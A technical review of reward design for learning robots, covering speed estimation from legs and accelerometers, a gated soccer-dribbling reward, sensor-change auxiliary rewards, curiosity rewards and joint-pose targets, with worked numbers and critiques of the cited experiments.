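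Hafner and colleagues also tested the two-legged robots on passive skates. The robots learned to skate in about as many attempts as they had needed to learn to walk. The no-slip assumption holds fairly well on skates, better than it would on ice, because a rolling wheel touches the ground at a point that is momentarily at rest. The researchers measured the wheels' rotation to track four points on each rim, and the program used the lowest point to estimate speed. For a single wheel, that point is never more than 45 degrees from the true contact, and the estimate averages about 90% of the true speed.

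The three-legged robot's result deserves the most suspicion. The paper lists it as learning to walk forward after 240 simulated attempts, with a final speed of 0.01 m/s, or 20 cm in a 20-second attempt. Hafner and colleagues counted a walking task as learned when the measured reward passed a level meant to correspond to about 0.1 m/s, or when learning converged, whichever came first. The robot barely moved, so either learning converged early or the measured reward passed the threshold without the robot reaching the intended speed.

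The paper doesn't explain the number. The closest it comes is a remark, when introducing the robot, that the robot will almost inevitably have to rely on friction. A robot with three legs and ball-shaped feet cannot lift one foot and stay balanced on the other two for long, so it has to drag its feet, and the no-slip estimate fails when feet drag. The paper doesn't include a plot of estimated speed against the simulator's true speed, which would have settled whether the robot was exploiting the reward.

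### Combining legs and accelerometer

Adding up accelerations also gives a speed, and this does not depend on the feet. But the sum drifts. Engineers usually combine the two sources in a Kalman filter, a program that predicts the next value from one sensor and corrects it with another, weighting each by how large its errors are supposed to be. For speed, a simple version does two things at each step of length Δt:

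v̂ ← v̂ + aΔt

v̂ ← v̂ + K(v_leg − v̂)

Here v̂ is the estimated speed, a the measured acceleration, v_leg the speed calculated from the legs, and K a weight between 0 and 1. If the inertial unit's estimate of level is off by one degree, a small part of gravity is counted as forward acceleration, about 0.17 m/s². Without correction, v̂ is off by 1.7 m/s after ten seconds. With K = 0.05 and 50 steps a second, this error settles at about 6.5 cm/s. The correction also adds any error in v_leg to the estimate.

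Smith and colleagues used such a filter on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with contact sensors in its feet. When a sensor fires, the program treats that foot as stationary and corrects its speed estimate. It therefore doesn't have to guess which foot is on the ground, but it still assumes that the foot doesn't slip.

Smith and colleagues' reward makes limited use of the speed estimate. The robot imitates a recorded motion, and 75% of the reward's weight goes to matching joint angles, joint speeds and foot positions. The other 25% goes to the motion of the body as a whole, with velocity accounting for 10 of those 25 percentage points. Errors in the speed estimate therefore have little effect on the reward. But a robot that reproduced the leg movements perfectly while slipping on the spot would still earn at least three quarters of the maximum. Smith and colleagues first trained the motions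 in simulation, where the simulated robot learned to travel, so the real robot had less to gain from slipping on the spot.

The robot that Bohlinger and colleagues trained had no contact sensors, and its main reward signal was its estimated speed. They compared two estimates with the true speed. Integrating acceleration alone worked well after calibration but drifted within seconds. Adding speed calculated from the legs' motion stopped most of the drift but made the estimate systematically too low. Their program treats all four feet as always on the ground, so it counts a foot swinging forward relative to the body as the body moving backward, which lowers the estimate.

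For walking at a target speed, the tracking term is 1 whenever the estimated speed lies between the target and twice the target, so an estimate that is 20% too low does little harm. With a target of 0.5 m/s, the robot has to walk at least 0.625 m/s to earn the full reward, which is faster than intended but still the intended behaviour. The wide band allows for estimation errors like this as long as the estimate rises whenever the true speed does.

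The robot learned to trot indoors at up to 0.85 m/s from 500 seconds of training data, collected over 25 minutes with 15 falls. On the cobblestones, it reached 0.25 m/s with the same method and 0.33 m/s with a variant that adds the robot's corrections to a ready-made stepping rhythm.

To teach the robot to walk in any direction in simulation, they had used a curriculum that adds a new direction once the robot reaches at least 95% of the target speed in the current one. On hardware, noise and drift made the speed estimate too inaccurate for this finer judgement. An estimate more than 5% too low would hold back even a robot walking at exactly the target speed.

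Without the curriculum, the version with direct control of the joints ended up just standing still. For a forward target, the formula gives 0.5 per step for standing still, half the maximum, with no risk of a fall or a penalty for moving sideways. That probably encouraged standing, although the same version also had trouble with the task in simulation, where the speed was known exactly.

The robot's behaviour also affects how good the estimate is. Early in training, random exploration makes the legs jitter. Bohlinger and colleagues report that this jitter made the speed estimate inaccurate, so the reward was least reliable at that stage. Part of their remedy was to smooth the joint commands with a filter that still lets fast movements through.

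Better information about the feet would help both kinds of estimate. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) cites two earlier studies that put inertial units on the feet of a humanoid and a four-legged robot to improve state estimation. A tracking camera on the robot is another option.

The estimator can also be learned. *TRACE* (2026) trains one for legged robots with unreliable foot contact and tests it on grass, hard ground, stairs and a 72 m mixed outdoor course. It also measures the estimator's error in simulation on three walking policies not used to train it. For a reward, the test on new policies matters more than the terrain tests, because the gait keeps changing as the robot learns, and an estimator that fits only one gait could reward another for the wrong reason.

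### Rewarding acceleration instead

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, try to avoid measuring speed altogether. Their reward for a walking humanoid uses only the inertial unit. The program sets a reference speed that rises gradually to the commanded 0.5 m/s, and calculates at each step what acceleration would keep the robot on it. Writing g for this goal acceleration, a for the measured one (both smoothed over about a quarter of a second, since a walking body speeds up and slows down within every step) and a_max for the largest acceleration allowed, the first term is

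r_acc = a(2g − a)/a_max²

This is highest when a equals g, and zero when the robot stands still. At a steady walk the required acceleration is zero as well, so the term pays nothing. A second term therefore rewards the robot for holding the reference speed:

r_hold = exp(−(v̂ − v_ref)²/(0.25 v_cmd²))

where v_cmd is the commanded speed, v_ref the reference speed and v̂ the sum of the robot's own accelerations. So the speed estimate is back, and without any correction from the legs.

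In simulation, both humanoids learned to walk from 12 to 14 minutes of data in all four runs, and reached 0.48 m/s. But the simulated inertial unit has no noise or bias. On a real robot, the one-degree tilt error from the filter example would make v̂ wrong by 0.5 m/s after three seconds, which is as much as the commanded speed. An attempt lasts twelve seconds. Bohlinger and Peters expect errors to accumulate in the second term on hardware, and leave tests on physical robots to later work. Their comparisons vary the joint stiffness, the learning set-up and the use of mirrored data, but all use the same reward, so the experiments do not show how it compares with one based on measured speed.

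### A ball that leaves the camera's view

A walking robot's speed estimate is always somewhat wrong, whereas a camera can measure a ball's position well, but only while the ball is in view. The soccer robot of Gao and colleagues, a NAO humanoid, has to dribble a ball into a goal using only its own cameras. One Kalman filter estimates the robot's position on the field, and another tracks the ball, whose position is a guess while it is out of view.

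At each step, the reward is

r = χ(r_app + r_goal + r_bear) − 0.5(1 − V) min(τ/0.5, 1) − 0.01‖a‖² − 0.001 + 10G + r_end

V is 1 if the robot sees the ball at the end of the step and 0 otherwise, τ is the time in seconds since the last sighting, and a is the movement command. G is 1 if the estimated ball position has crossed the goal line, and r_end is an extra reward at the end of an attempt. The gate χ is 1 only if the ball stayed in view throughout the step.

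| Term | What it pays for | How it handles a doubtful estimate |
|---|---|---|
| r_app | Getting closer to the ball | Gated and clipped; switched off when a successful dribble carries the ball away from the robot |
| r_goal | The ball getting closer to the goal | Gated |
| r_bear | Facing the ball | Gated and clipped |
| Lost-ball penalty | Up to −0.5 per step, reached half a second after the last sighting | Needs only a clock and the visibility flag |
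| Effort and time | −0.01 times the squared size of the command, and −0.001 per step | Needs no estimate |
| Goal bonus | +10 | Neither gated nor clipped |

The gate turns off the progress term while the ball is out of sight and for the step in which it reappears. That step is the risky one because the ball's estimated position can jump. If the tracker places the unseen ball 2 m from the goal and the robot then sees it at 1.5 m, an ungated progress term would reward the half-metre change as if the robot had just kicked the ball.

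With gating, the distances in between no longer cancel, because the sum leaves out movement that happens out of view. A robot could in principle push the ball forward in view, let it roll back unseen, and be rewarded again for the same half metre. Clipping also breaks the cancellation. If the limit were 5 cm per step, an error that made the ball seem 30 cm farther away in one step would subtract only 5 cm from the total, and its gradual correction over the next ten steps would add 30 cm.

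The penalty for losing sight of the ball discourages the first trick. At the nominal 30 steps a second, the robot loses 11.5 points for one second without a sighting, more than it gains from a goal. This trains the robot to keep looking at the ball, but it also encourages caution, since standing still and watching the ball loses only 0.03 points a second, before counting any false progress from jitter.

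The goal bonus is the least protected term. It uses the estimated ball position even when the ball is out of view, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it can fire falsely. The estimate can be wrong even when the camera has just seen the ball, because the camera measures where the ball is relative to the robot, and the program needs the robot's own position and heading to place it on the field. If the heading is wrong by 5 degrees, a ball 2 m away is misplaced by 17 cm, which could move it from one side of a goalpost to the other. The gate would not catch this because it checks the ball's visibility, not the robot's position. For their hardware results, Gao and colleagues counted goals physically scored, but they do not report how many times the bonus fired falsely.

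### The soccer results

The robot trained on a half-field of 7 by 4.8 m. It started at the centre, and an operator placed the ball at three spots in the penalty box in turn. Gao and colleagues compared four methods, all given the same 50 expert demonstrations. Three of the methods then used reinforcement learning and could collect up to 7,000 steps of experience.

The full method has a memory trained to predict where the ball will be. It updates its estimate of the ball's position from a sighting when there is one, and from its own prediction when there isn't. The second method has a general-purpose memory (a recurrent network called a GRU), the third has no memory, and the fourth only imitates the demonstrations. During training on hardware, the full method scored nine goals, the second scored four, and the other two scored none. However, the full method ran for 62 minutes and the second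 for only 40, and at 40 minutes the full method led by only five goals to four.

In the validation, each robot had 16 minutes to score from five positions, two of them new. The robot using the full method scored from all five within ten minutes. The robot with the general-purpose memory also scored five times but needed the full 16 minutes. If a success is defined as a goal within four minutes, their success rates were 100% and 80%, and the other two methods had 0%. The policy without memory scored once, evidently after the four-minute limit.

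With only five attempts, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 48% at the 95% confidence level, and it cannot be statistically distinguished from four out of five. The gap between 100% and 0% is much too large to be luck in the validation attempts, but each method was trained only once on the robot, and a second run might have gone differently. The paper attributes the 100% to 30 minutes of experience, but the training run lasted 62 minutes, and it is not clear which stage of the run produced the tested policy.

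The simulation study provides stronger evidence, with five training runs per method and 330 test attempts at every checkpoint. The tests included camera blackouts, moving balls and kicks that the robot couldn't see. Averaged over the first 60,000 training steps, the success rates were 60% for the predictive memory, 47% for the general-purpose memory, 4% for imitation and 0.6% for the learner without memory. The difference between the two memories had a 95% interval of about 4 to 22 percentage points, but it had disappeared by 100,000 steps. These rates also depend on an estimated ball position, although only on estimates from fresh sightings.

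### What the memory adds, and what the gate adds

In these experiments, having some kind of memory accounts for nearly all of the difference between success and failure, and the predictive version mainly makes learning faster. Gao and colleagues credit the learned belief rather than the network's added capacity, but they matched only the width of the two memories' outputs, not the number of parameters. The predictive memory also differs from the GRU both in being trained to predict and in how it handles missing sightings, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

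The paper compares the learning methods on one gated reward and includes no run in which the gate stays open, so these results don't test the reward itself. They support only the conclusion that gating isn't enough by itself, since the learner without memory failed with it. It remains unknown whether, without the gate, the robot would have learned to score or would have collected reward from jumps in the ball estimate instead.

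The missing experiment would be easy to run in simulation. One would train the full method with the reward as published, with the goal bonus gated as well, and with χ fixed at 1, then use the simulator's true ball position to count false goals and false progress under each reward. On hardware, the operator already resets the ball after every attempt and could record whether it was really in the goal.

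## Rewarding changes in the raw readings

A designer can avoid estimating speed or position by splitting the reward in two. A yes-or-no signal defines success, and a set of simple extra rewards gets the robot to move things around until it succeeds for the first time by accident. In 2020, Hertweck and colleagues, a group at DeepMind, proposed that the extra rewards should pay for changing a sensor reading, whatever the change means for the task. They called the resulting behaviours simple sensor intentions. A robot that learns to trigger its touch sensor, or to move a patch of red across the camera image, will end up handling the red block, and sooner or later it may lift it. (The same group's walking rewards took the other route and estimated speed from the legs.)

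The robot needs the extra rewards because the success signal stays at zero until the first success, which random movement may never produce. In a simulated lifting task, a robot with only the success signal did not learn to lift.

### Two formulas

The designer first turns the observation o into a single number, z = f(o), with a known minimum and maximum. For a joint angle or a touch sensor, f can simply return the reading. One kind of reward then pays for being near a set point ẑ:

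r = 1 − |z − ẑ| / (z_max − z_min)

Hertweck and colleagues use the two ends of each reading's range as set points, so each reading gives two tasks, "minimise" and "maximise". Suppose a gripper's finger angle runs from 0 (open) to 0.8 radians (closed). In the "maximise" task, the set point ẑ is 0.8, so the reward is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25 at 0.2 radians and 1 at every step when the gripper is closed.

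The other kind pays for a change in a chosen direction:

r = α(zₜ − zₜ₋₁) / (z_max − z_min)

Here α is 1 for "increase" and −1 for "decrease". Let z be the horizontal position, from 0 to 63, of a red block in an image 64 pixels wide. If the block moves from column 20 to column 23 in one step, the reward is 3/63, or about 0.05, for "increase" and −3/63 for "decrease".

These rewards telescope like a progress term that keeps its negative values. Pushing the block from column 20 to the right edge earns 0.68 in total. Moving it to column 40 and back earns 0.32 and then loses 0.32. If the program set negative rewards to zero, five such round trips would earn 1.59, more than pushing the block to the edge. When Hertweck and colleagues removed the penalty, the robot found an even easier method, which was to wave its gripper in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block.

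Over 200 steps, a set-point reward can total 200, while the change reward as written can total at most 1. Hertweck and colleagues therefore scale up the change rewards until the best average total is also about 200.

### Turning an image into a number

A separate task for every pixel of a camera image would be far too many to learn. Hertweck and colleagues reduce the image to two numbers. Their program marks the pixels that fall within a chosen colour range, which gives a mask, and takes the mask's mean position along each axis. For the horizontal axis, let m(x) be 1 if column x contains at least one matching pixel and 0 otherwise. The mean is

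z_x = Σ x·m(x) / Σ m(x)

A block that covers columns 30 to 37 has a mean of 33.5. The formula printed in the paper divides by the width of the image instead of the number of matching columns, so it would give 268/64, or about 4.2, and the value would rise if the block moved closer to the camera and looked wider. An implementation needs to divide by the number of matching columns to get the mean that the text describes.

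When no pixel matches, the program uses the last known value. A change reward is then zero while the block is hidden, and when the block reappears, the robot receives the reward for the whole displacement at once. The gate on the soccer robot's reward withholds exactly this delayed reward, but giving it here is fairly safe because the rewards still telescope. A set-point reward is easier to exploit, because a robot could push the block to the edge of the image, cover it and keep receiving nearly the full reward wherever the block went next.

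Covering part of the block also moves the mean. If the gripper hides columns 30 to 33, the mean jumps from 33.5 to 35.5 although the block has not moved. Small shifts like this did not prevent learning. The simulated robot still learned to lift when a second block or part of the basket had the same colour. But as Hertweck and colleagues increased the share of background that matched the block's colour, the robot eventually stopped learning to handle the block and instead moved the mean by covering background pixels with its arm.

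### Separate policies that share their data

The extra rewards feed into Scheduled Auxiliary Control, a method that Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning by Playing*. Every reward, including the success signal, gets its own policy. A scheduler divides each attempt into stretches and picks one policy to control the robot during each. In the experiments by Hertweck and colleagues, an attempt has three stretches, each lasting 200 steps, or ten seconds.

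All the data goes into one store, and every policy learns from all of it, because the program can compute every reward for every stored step, whichever policy was in control. If the robot happens to lift the block while trying to move red to the right, the lifting policy learns from that step too. One policy can also leave the robot in a situation that helps another learn. Riedmiller and colleagues point out that a policy that moves an object leaves the hand close to it, which makes lifting easier to discover.

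The scheduler can choose policies at random or learn from experience. The learned version keeps a table of the average main-task return that followed each choice over the last 50 attempts, given the choices made earlier in that attempt. It picks a policy with probability proportional to exp(Q/η), where Q is that average and η controls how strongly the scheduler favours policies with higher averages. At η = 1, it picks a policy with an average of 2 about seven times as often as one with an average of 0.

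*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common alternative, which is to add the exploration reward and the task reward in one weighted sum. Any flaw in the exploration reward then affects what the final policy is trained to achieve. With separate policies, the main policy maximises the success signal alone, so a bad auxiliary reward wastes robot time without changing which behaviour scores best. In the simulated lifting task, the reward for moving the block down in the image was nearly useless because the block usually lay near the bottom already, but the robot still learned to lift. The background experiment shows that this protection is limited, because the robot may never see a success to learn from if exploitation takes over all the auxiliary policies.

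In *What, not how*, Vezzani, Neunert and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches on a real arm learning to insert a peg. They wrote seven rewards, for reaching the peg, opening the gripper, grasping, lifting, pushing the peg towards the hole, aligning it and inserting it. When they averaged the seven into one reward, the robot learned to reach the peg and push it near the hole, then made no further progress. When they gave each reward its own policy, the robot first inserted the peg after about 5,000 attempts, or nearly five days.

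After 21 days, the robot succeeded in 85% of attempts when the peg's star-shaped tip started in the right orientation, and in 73% when it had to turn the tip first. None of the rewards were for turning the tip, and the gripper could not rotate that way. The robot learned to drop the peg, preferably on the sloping sides of the basket, until it landed in the right orientation. A new policy that started with the stored data from the first run reached 90%.

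The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of separate policies, because the version that had them also used a different, hierarchical policy network. It is also weak evidence about raw readings, because the rewards depended on the peg's position, which three cameras measured from printed markers on the peg.

### The experiments with raw readings

Hertweck and colleagues used a Sawyer arm for all their tasks. In simulation, 64 copies of the robot collected data in parallel, so the simulation training figures are per copy.

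| Task | Auxiliary rewards | Training | Success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block, simulated | 4, for changes in the block's image position | About 4,000 attempts per copy | Grasp sensor on and gripper more than 15 cm up |
| Stack two blocks, simulated | Set points for the blocks' image positions | About 20,000 attempts per copy | One block on the other and gripper open |
| Lift a block, real | 4 for changes in image position, 2 for touch | About 9,000 attempts, 6 days | Same as in simulation |
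| Catch a ball in a cup, real | 4, for changes in the ball's image position | About 4,000 attempts, 3 days | Ball in cup, from motion capture |

In the last task, a ball hangs from the robot's wrist on a 40 cm string, and the robot has to swing it up and catch it. The same kind of image reward worked for both this fast movement and slow lifting, which is the best evidence that the rewards are general. For the real robot, Hertweck and colleagues show learning curves and describe the lifting as reliable, but they give no success rate over a set number of test attempts.

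The stacking result is much less practical than the others. Twenty thousand attempts on each of 64 copies is 1.28 million in total. At the pace of the real lifting experiment, about 1,500 attempts a day, one robot would need more than two years.

In simulation, set-point and change rewards taught lifting about equally well. Moving the camera that supplied the reward changed the speed of learning, but the simulated robot learned from all three angles. With the learned scheduler, it also learned from 22 auxiliary rewards based on touch, joint angles and image positions.

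Hertweck and colleagues avoided choosing a colour by adding up the rewards over many colour ranges. The simulated robot then learned to lift the block even though the block's colour changed at every attempt. On the real arm, they swapped the object several times during training, and performance dropped after each swap but recovered with more practice.

Training takes longer when the reward doesn't use the block's position. In simulation, the robot learned to lift faster with a hand-designed reward for reaching and grasping, computed from the block's position. On hardware, Riedmiller and colleagues had taught a different arm to lift in about 1,200 attempts, or 10 hours, using rewards for opening and closing the fingers, for bringing the hand to the block and for the block's height. That was between a seventh and an eighth of the attempts the Sawyer needed, although the two experiments also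 used different learning algorithms. After training, Riedmiller's arm succeeded in all of about 50 test attempts.

### How much the designer still has to know

Hertweck and colleagues argue that their method needs less prior knowledge than a hand-designed reward. This is true of the auxiliary rewards, because nobody has to calibrate a camera or work out an object's pose. But the designers still choose the sensors and cameras, the range of each reading, the colours, the set points, the relative size of the rewards and the length of each stretch. In the ball task, they also set the joint limits so that both cameras could always see the ball and the cup. The cameras were fixed around the workspace, so even the auxiliary rewards relied partly on sensors outside the robot.

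The success signal also requires knowledge. For lifting, the robot could compute it from its own joint angles and grasp sensor. For catching the ball in the cup, Hertweck and colleagues installed a Vicon motion-capture system, which tracked the ball and cup to detect catches and triggered the resets between attempts. The policy learned from camera images and joint readings, as the paper claims, but its catch reward depended on the motion capture.

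The motion capture was probably avoidable. The cup had a net so that the cameras could see the ball inside it, and a success detector trained on those images might have worked instead, but Hertweck and colleagues did not try this. Their experiment shows that a robot can explore without measuring the task quantity, but in this task it still needed an external instrument to recognise success.

### What came after

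The colour mask was the most obviously hand-made part, so learned image features were a natural replacement. *Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control* (2019) had already defined four exploration rewards for each keypoint, a point in the image that a network learns to track. *Representation Matters* (Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues, 2020) compared several kinds of learned features with the colour mask on simulated lifting, stacking and pushing. Each feature defined two tasks, one to minimise its value and one to maximise it.

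The robot learned more slowly with sixteen features, which made 32 tasks, than with two features and four tasks. Features worked well when each described one thing, such as the position of one object, but not when they mixed several things, because a robot can hardly learn to control a number that changes with everything in the scene. Wulfmeier and colleagues trained the features on images from a robot that had already learned to stack, and for the small sets they picked relevant features by hand. The prior knowledge that had been in the colour ranges was now in the training data and the choice of features.

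Curiosity rewards do away with chosen readings altogether. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, train a model to predict what will happen next and reward the robot where the prediction is wrong:

r = tanh(η_r(ŝ − s)²)

Here ŝ is the predicted next state, s the actual one and η_r a scale factor. With no task reward, a simulated arm learned to push two cubes around, then to lift them, and later to balance them on their edges. Each behaviour faded as the model learned to predict it, so Groth and colleagues saved copies of the policy during training. When reused as auxiliary skills for a new task, these copies worked about as well as a hand-designed series of tasks.

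All of this was in simulation, and sensor noise is a bigger problem for curiosity than for simple sensor intentions. No model can predict random noise, so the robot keeps getting a curiosity reward from a noisy reading for as long as it stays noisy. In a signed change reward, the noise largely cancels out.

Others kept the scheduler and changed the source of the tasks. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) learns the auxiliary rewards from examples. Its scheduler picks the main task with a fixed probability and divides the remaining probability equally among the auxiliary tasks. In *Towards A Unified Agent with Foundation Models*, Di Palo, Byravan and colleagues (2023) used language and vision-language models to direct exploration and schedule skills, again for simulated stacking. *SENSEI* (2025) uses a vision-language model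 to train a reward that is highest at interesting moments. On a simulated desk, its robot completed most of the tasks more often during free exploration than one driven by Plan2Explore, an earlier curiosity method.

Two papers from 2026 on hands and touch are more sceptical of raw readings. *ContactExplorer* argues that force signals are too noisy and jumpy to reward directly, and that rewarding new distances between hand and object may never lead to contact. It instead rewards new combinations of fingers and the object regions they touch, which requires knowing where on the object each finger is. *PlayPolicy* argues that curiosity does not steer a robot towards safe contact with objects, and learns from human play instead.

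*Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (2026) stays closer to the original idea. Its robot has a model that predicts touch, among other things, and explores wherever that model is uncertain. It receives no task reward during exploration. Afterwards, a program adds the task reward to the stored data and trains a policy on it without further interaction. The designer can therefore write the task reward after the robot finishes exploring, but still needs a way to compute it from what the robot recorded.

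## Defining the reward by joint positions (configuration space)

A set-point reward for one reading, such as the angle of a gripper's finger, extends easily to all the joints of an arm. The designer picks a target pose q*, which is a list with one angle per joint, and rewards the robot for bringing its measured angles q close to it:

r = −(q − q*)ᵀW(q − q*)

W is a matrix of weights. If W is diagonal, the reward is the negative of a weighted sum of squared angle errors. The configuration space is the set of all possible lists q, and each point in it fixes the pose of the whole arm.

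Joint encoders are usually the most precise sensors on a robot. They work in the dark, and the robot needs them anyway to control its motors. Their noise hardly varies with the pose, so it biases a squared-error reward by nearly the same small amount in every pose.

Instead of calculating q*, a person can move the arm by hand to where it should end up and store the encoder readings. Roboticists call this kinaesthetic teaching. In *Collaborative Robot Learning from Demonstrations using Hidden Markov Model State Distribution* (2018), a teacher guides the arms of a Baxter robot through a pick-and-place task while a program records all 14 joint angles and the state of the grippers. The teacher does not need to convert positions in the room into the robot's coordinates, but the robot must be able to read its joint angles while somebody moves it.

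A taught target also tolerates a constant encoder offset. If the shoulder encoder reads one degree too high during both teaching and learning, the error cancels in q − q*. It no longer cancels if the offset changes after teaching, for instance because a technician replaces a motor. The error also doesn't cancel if the target was calculated from a drawing of the workspace.

### From joint angles to the hand

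Forward kinematics is the calculation that turns joint angles into the position of the hand, x = f(q). Take an arm that moves in a plane and has two links of 0.5 m each. Let q₁ be the shoulder angle and q₂ the angle of the elbow relative to the upper arm. The tip is then at

x = 0.5 cos q₁ + 0.5 cos(q₁ + q₂)

y = 0.5 sin q₁ + 0.5 sin(q₁ + q₂)

Small errors in the joint angles move the calculated tip by approximately

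δx ≈ Jδq

where J is the Jacobian, the same kind of matrix that converts a leg's joint speeds into the speed of its foot. When the arm is outstretched, a shoulder error swings the full metre and an elbow error swings half a metre. Suppose each encoder is off by 0.1°, or 0.00175 radians. The tip error is then at most 1.75 + 0.87 = 2.6 mm. A camera that locates the tip to within 1 cm is almost four times less accurate. Both accuracies are assumed figures, and the calculation treats the links as rigid. An encoder does not register a link that bends under load, or play in the gears beyond it.

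The Jacobian also helps in choosing W. With equal weights, a degree of error at the wrist is penalized as much as a degree at the shoulder, although the shoulder moves the hand much farther. Equal weights can be reasonable if the whole posture matters, perhaps after dividing each error by the joint's range of travel. If the hand's position matters more, a better choice is W = JᵀJ, with J calculated at the target. The weighted sum is then approximately the squared distance from the tip to its target.

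For a target of (0°, 90°), JᵀJ has 0.5 for the shoulder, 0.25 for the elbow and 0.25 in both off-diagonal entries. The off-diagonal entries matter because joint errors can add up or partly cancel at the tip. If both joints are off by 1°, a diagonal W gives the same reward whether the errors are in the same direction or in opposite directions, but the tip is off by 19.5 mm in the first case and only 8.7 mm in the second.

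In an arm with more joints than the task needs, some combinations of joint errors leave the hand where it is, and JᵀJ does not penalise them. Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes the reward favour the taught posture over others that put the hand in the same place. A designer can also set a joint's weight to zero if its angle doesn't matter, as with the last wrist joint when the tool is round.

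### One tip position, two poses

The main failure of a joint target is that it penalizes other poses that put the tip in the same place. The same two-link arm puts its tip at (0.5, 0.5) m with joint angles of (0°, 90°) or, with the elbow bent the other way, (90°, −90°). If a person teaches the first pose, the second differs from it by 90° at the shoulder and 180° at the elbow, so its reward is −12.3 with equal weights and angles in radians.

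An arm stretched out along the x-axis, at (0°, 0°), gets a reward of −2.5 although its tip is 71 cm from the target. That is higher than the reward for reaching the target with the "wrong" elbow. A robot that has reached the target this way can increase its reward by moving towards the taught pose. If it follows the straight path in configuration space, its tip moves 29 cm away from the target and then comes back.

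Using W = JᵀJ does not help, because the approximation holds only near the taught pose. It scores the second pose as if the tip were 1.1 m away.

One remedy is to store several target poses and reward closeness to the nearest one:

r = −min_k (q − q*_k)ᵀW(q − q*_k)

Two poses cover every solution for the two-link arm, but more complicated limbs have more solutions. *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning* (Bellegarda and Byl, 2019) describes Robosimian, a robot with four limbs. Each limb has three elbows that can each bend in two directions, which gives eight families of solutions for one position of the limb's end. An arm with seven joints usually has infinitely many solutions for one position and orientation of the hand, so no finite list of poses covers them all.

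The other remedy is to calculate the tip position f(q) from the encoder readings q and reward −‖f(q) − x*‖², where x* is the target position. This is a task-space reward, because it measures distance in the space where people describe the task. It gives the same reward for a tip position whichever way the elbow bends. It uses the same encoders as the joint target but also needs the lengths of the links. A constant encoder offset matters again, unless the designer obtains x* by moving the arm to the target and applying f to the readings. Even then, the offset cancels fully only in the taught pose.

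Distinguishing between the two elbow positions is useful when, for example, a shelf blocks one of them, because a taught pose specifies which one the robot should use.

### What joint angles leave out

Suppose a person teaches a robot "the block is lifted" by closing its gripper on a block, raising the arm and storing all the joint angles, including those of the fingers. The robot then gets the full reward if it raises an empty gripper and stops its fingers at the same width. Better encoders would not help, because the joint angles are the same in both cases.

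The reward needs a second signal, such as the reading from a touch sensor in the fingers or the current in the finger motor, which rises when something resists the grip. Let T be 1 when the sensor detects contact and 0 otherwise, and let D be the weighted squared joint error. Multiplying the usual reward, −D, by T gives −TD, which has its highest value, zero, whenever there is no contact, so the robot would learn to avoid touching the block. The product T exp(−D) works better because it is zero without contact and positive, up to 1, with contact. Even then, the robot might earn part of the reward by squeezing the edge of the bin.

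Force matters even more for tasks such as inserting a peg. *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (Barekatain, Habibi and Voos, 2024) separates tasks that a robot can do by repeating a movement from those that also require the right force. For rolling dough, wiping a board and grinding, it recommends recording a force profile along with the movement. A reward for wiping would also need a force term, because the robot's joint angles are almost the same when the sponge hovers a millimetre above the board as when it presses on it.

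A taught pose also becomes wrong if the target moves. If someone shifts the box by 5 cm, the robot still earns the full reward where the box used to be. A program could find the box with a camera and calculate a new q*, but that q* would include the camera's 1 cm error. The 2.6 mm accuracy is useful only if the target stays fixed relative to the robot's base.

Obstacles cause a different problem, since the shortest path between two poses may run through one. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning by Composing Solutions of Automatically Identified Subtasks* (Drummond, 2002) addresses this problem for a simulated two-joint arm. An obstacle blocks every pair of shoulder and elbow angles at which some part of the arm would hit it. Even a small object therefore becomes a long wall in configuration space, because as the shoulder rotates, the elbow can bend to keep the arm touching the object.

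If an outstretched arm with the 0.5 m links has to turn from 0° to 90° past a thin post 0.9 m from the shoulder, the elbow has to bend by about 52° to pass inside the post. The target elbow angle is 0°, so with equal weights that bend alone lowers the reward by 0.8 points per step. A learner can accept a temporary loss for a later gain, but it first has to discover the detour. Until then, leaning against the post is the best behaviour it has found. A reward based on distance in task space has the same weakness, except that it favours a straight line across the room instead of one in configuration space.

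Barekatain and colleagues suggest teaching the robot "via points", intermediate positions or poses that lead it through the critical parts of a task. The reward can use each via point as the target until the robot reaches it, then switch to the next. The policy's input must then indicate which via point is current, because the same joint angles earn different rewards at different stages.

### Taught poses on real robots

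If a robot already has q*, an ordinary position controller can often move the joints there without learning. A reward for reaching q* is more useful when getting there is difficult, for example because the robot has to push against something.

*Learning Robust Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search via Generative Motor Reflexes* (2018) comes close to this case. Its experiments, in simulation and on a real Kinova arm, include reaching a target state and fitting a wooden block into a hole with a light press fit. The policy sets the torques of six joints 20 times a second. The state consists of six joint positions and six joint speeds, and doesn't include the block or the hole. This state is enough if the gripper holds the block firmly and the hole stays in place, but an empty gripper could produce the same state.

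The clearest hardware example of a pure joint-position reward comes from Ahn, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ROBEL*, a set of benchmark tasks for inexpensive robots. Their D'Claw is a hand with three fingers and nine joints. In the "Pose" task, the fingers have to match a set of target angles, and the reward is

r = −‖q* − q‖ − 0.1‖q̇_fast‖

The first term is the distance in configuration space, unsquared and with all joints weighted equally. In the second term, q̇_fast contains only the speeds of joints that move faster than 0.5 radians per second. Ahn and colleagues trained the physical hand with several learning methods and describe this task as easier than the ones that involve objects. A program generated the targets, but the reward would be the same if a person had set them by moving the fingers.

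Their success measure is more lenient than the reward. It accepts an average error below 10° over the nine joints, so a hand with eight perfect joints and one that is 80° off would pass. The reward scores that hand about three times worse than one with all nine joints off by about 9°.

The experiment shows that a real hand can learn from its encoders alone, but the task involves no object, so it could not expose the empty-gripper failure. The most common maintenance problem was loose screws, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to vibration from repeated collisions. If a loose screw lets a finger shift relative to its motor, the calibration is wrong, because the encoder keeps giving the old angle and the stored target no longer describes the same pose.

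### Measuring the joint of the object

Many household objects have a joint of their own. A door turns on a hinge and a tap on an axle, so one angle describes how far the task has progressed. An encoder on the joint measures that angle directly, and the reward does not depend on how the robot holds the object.

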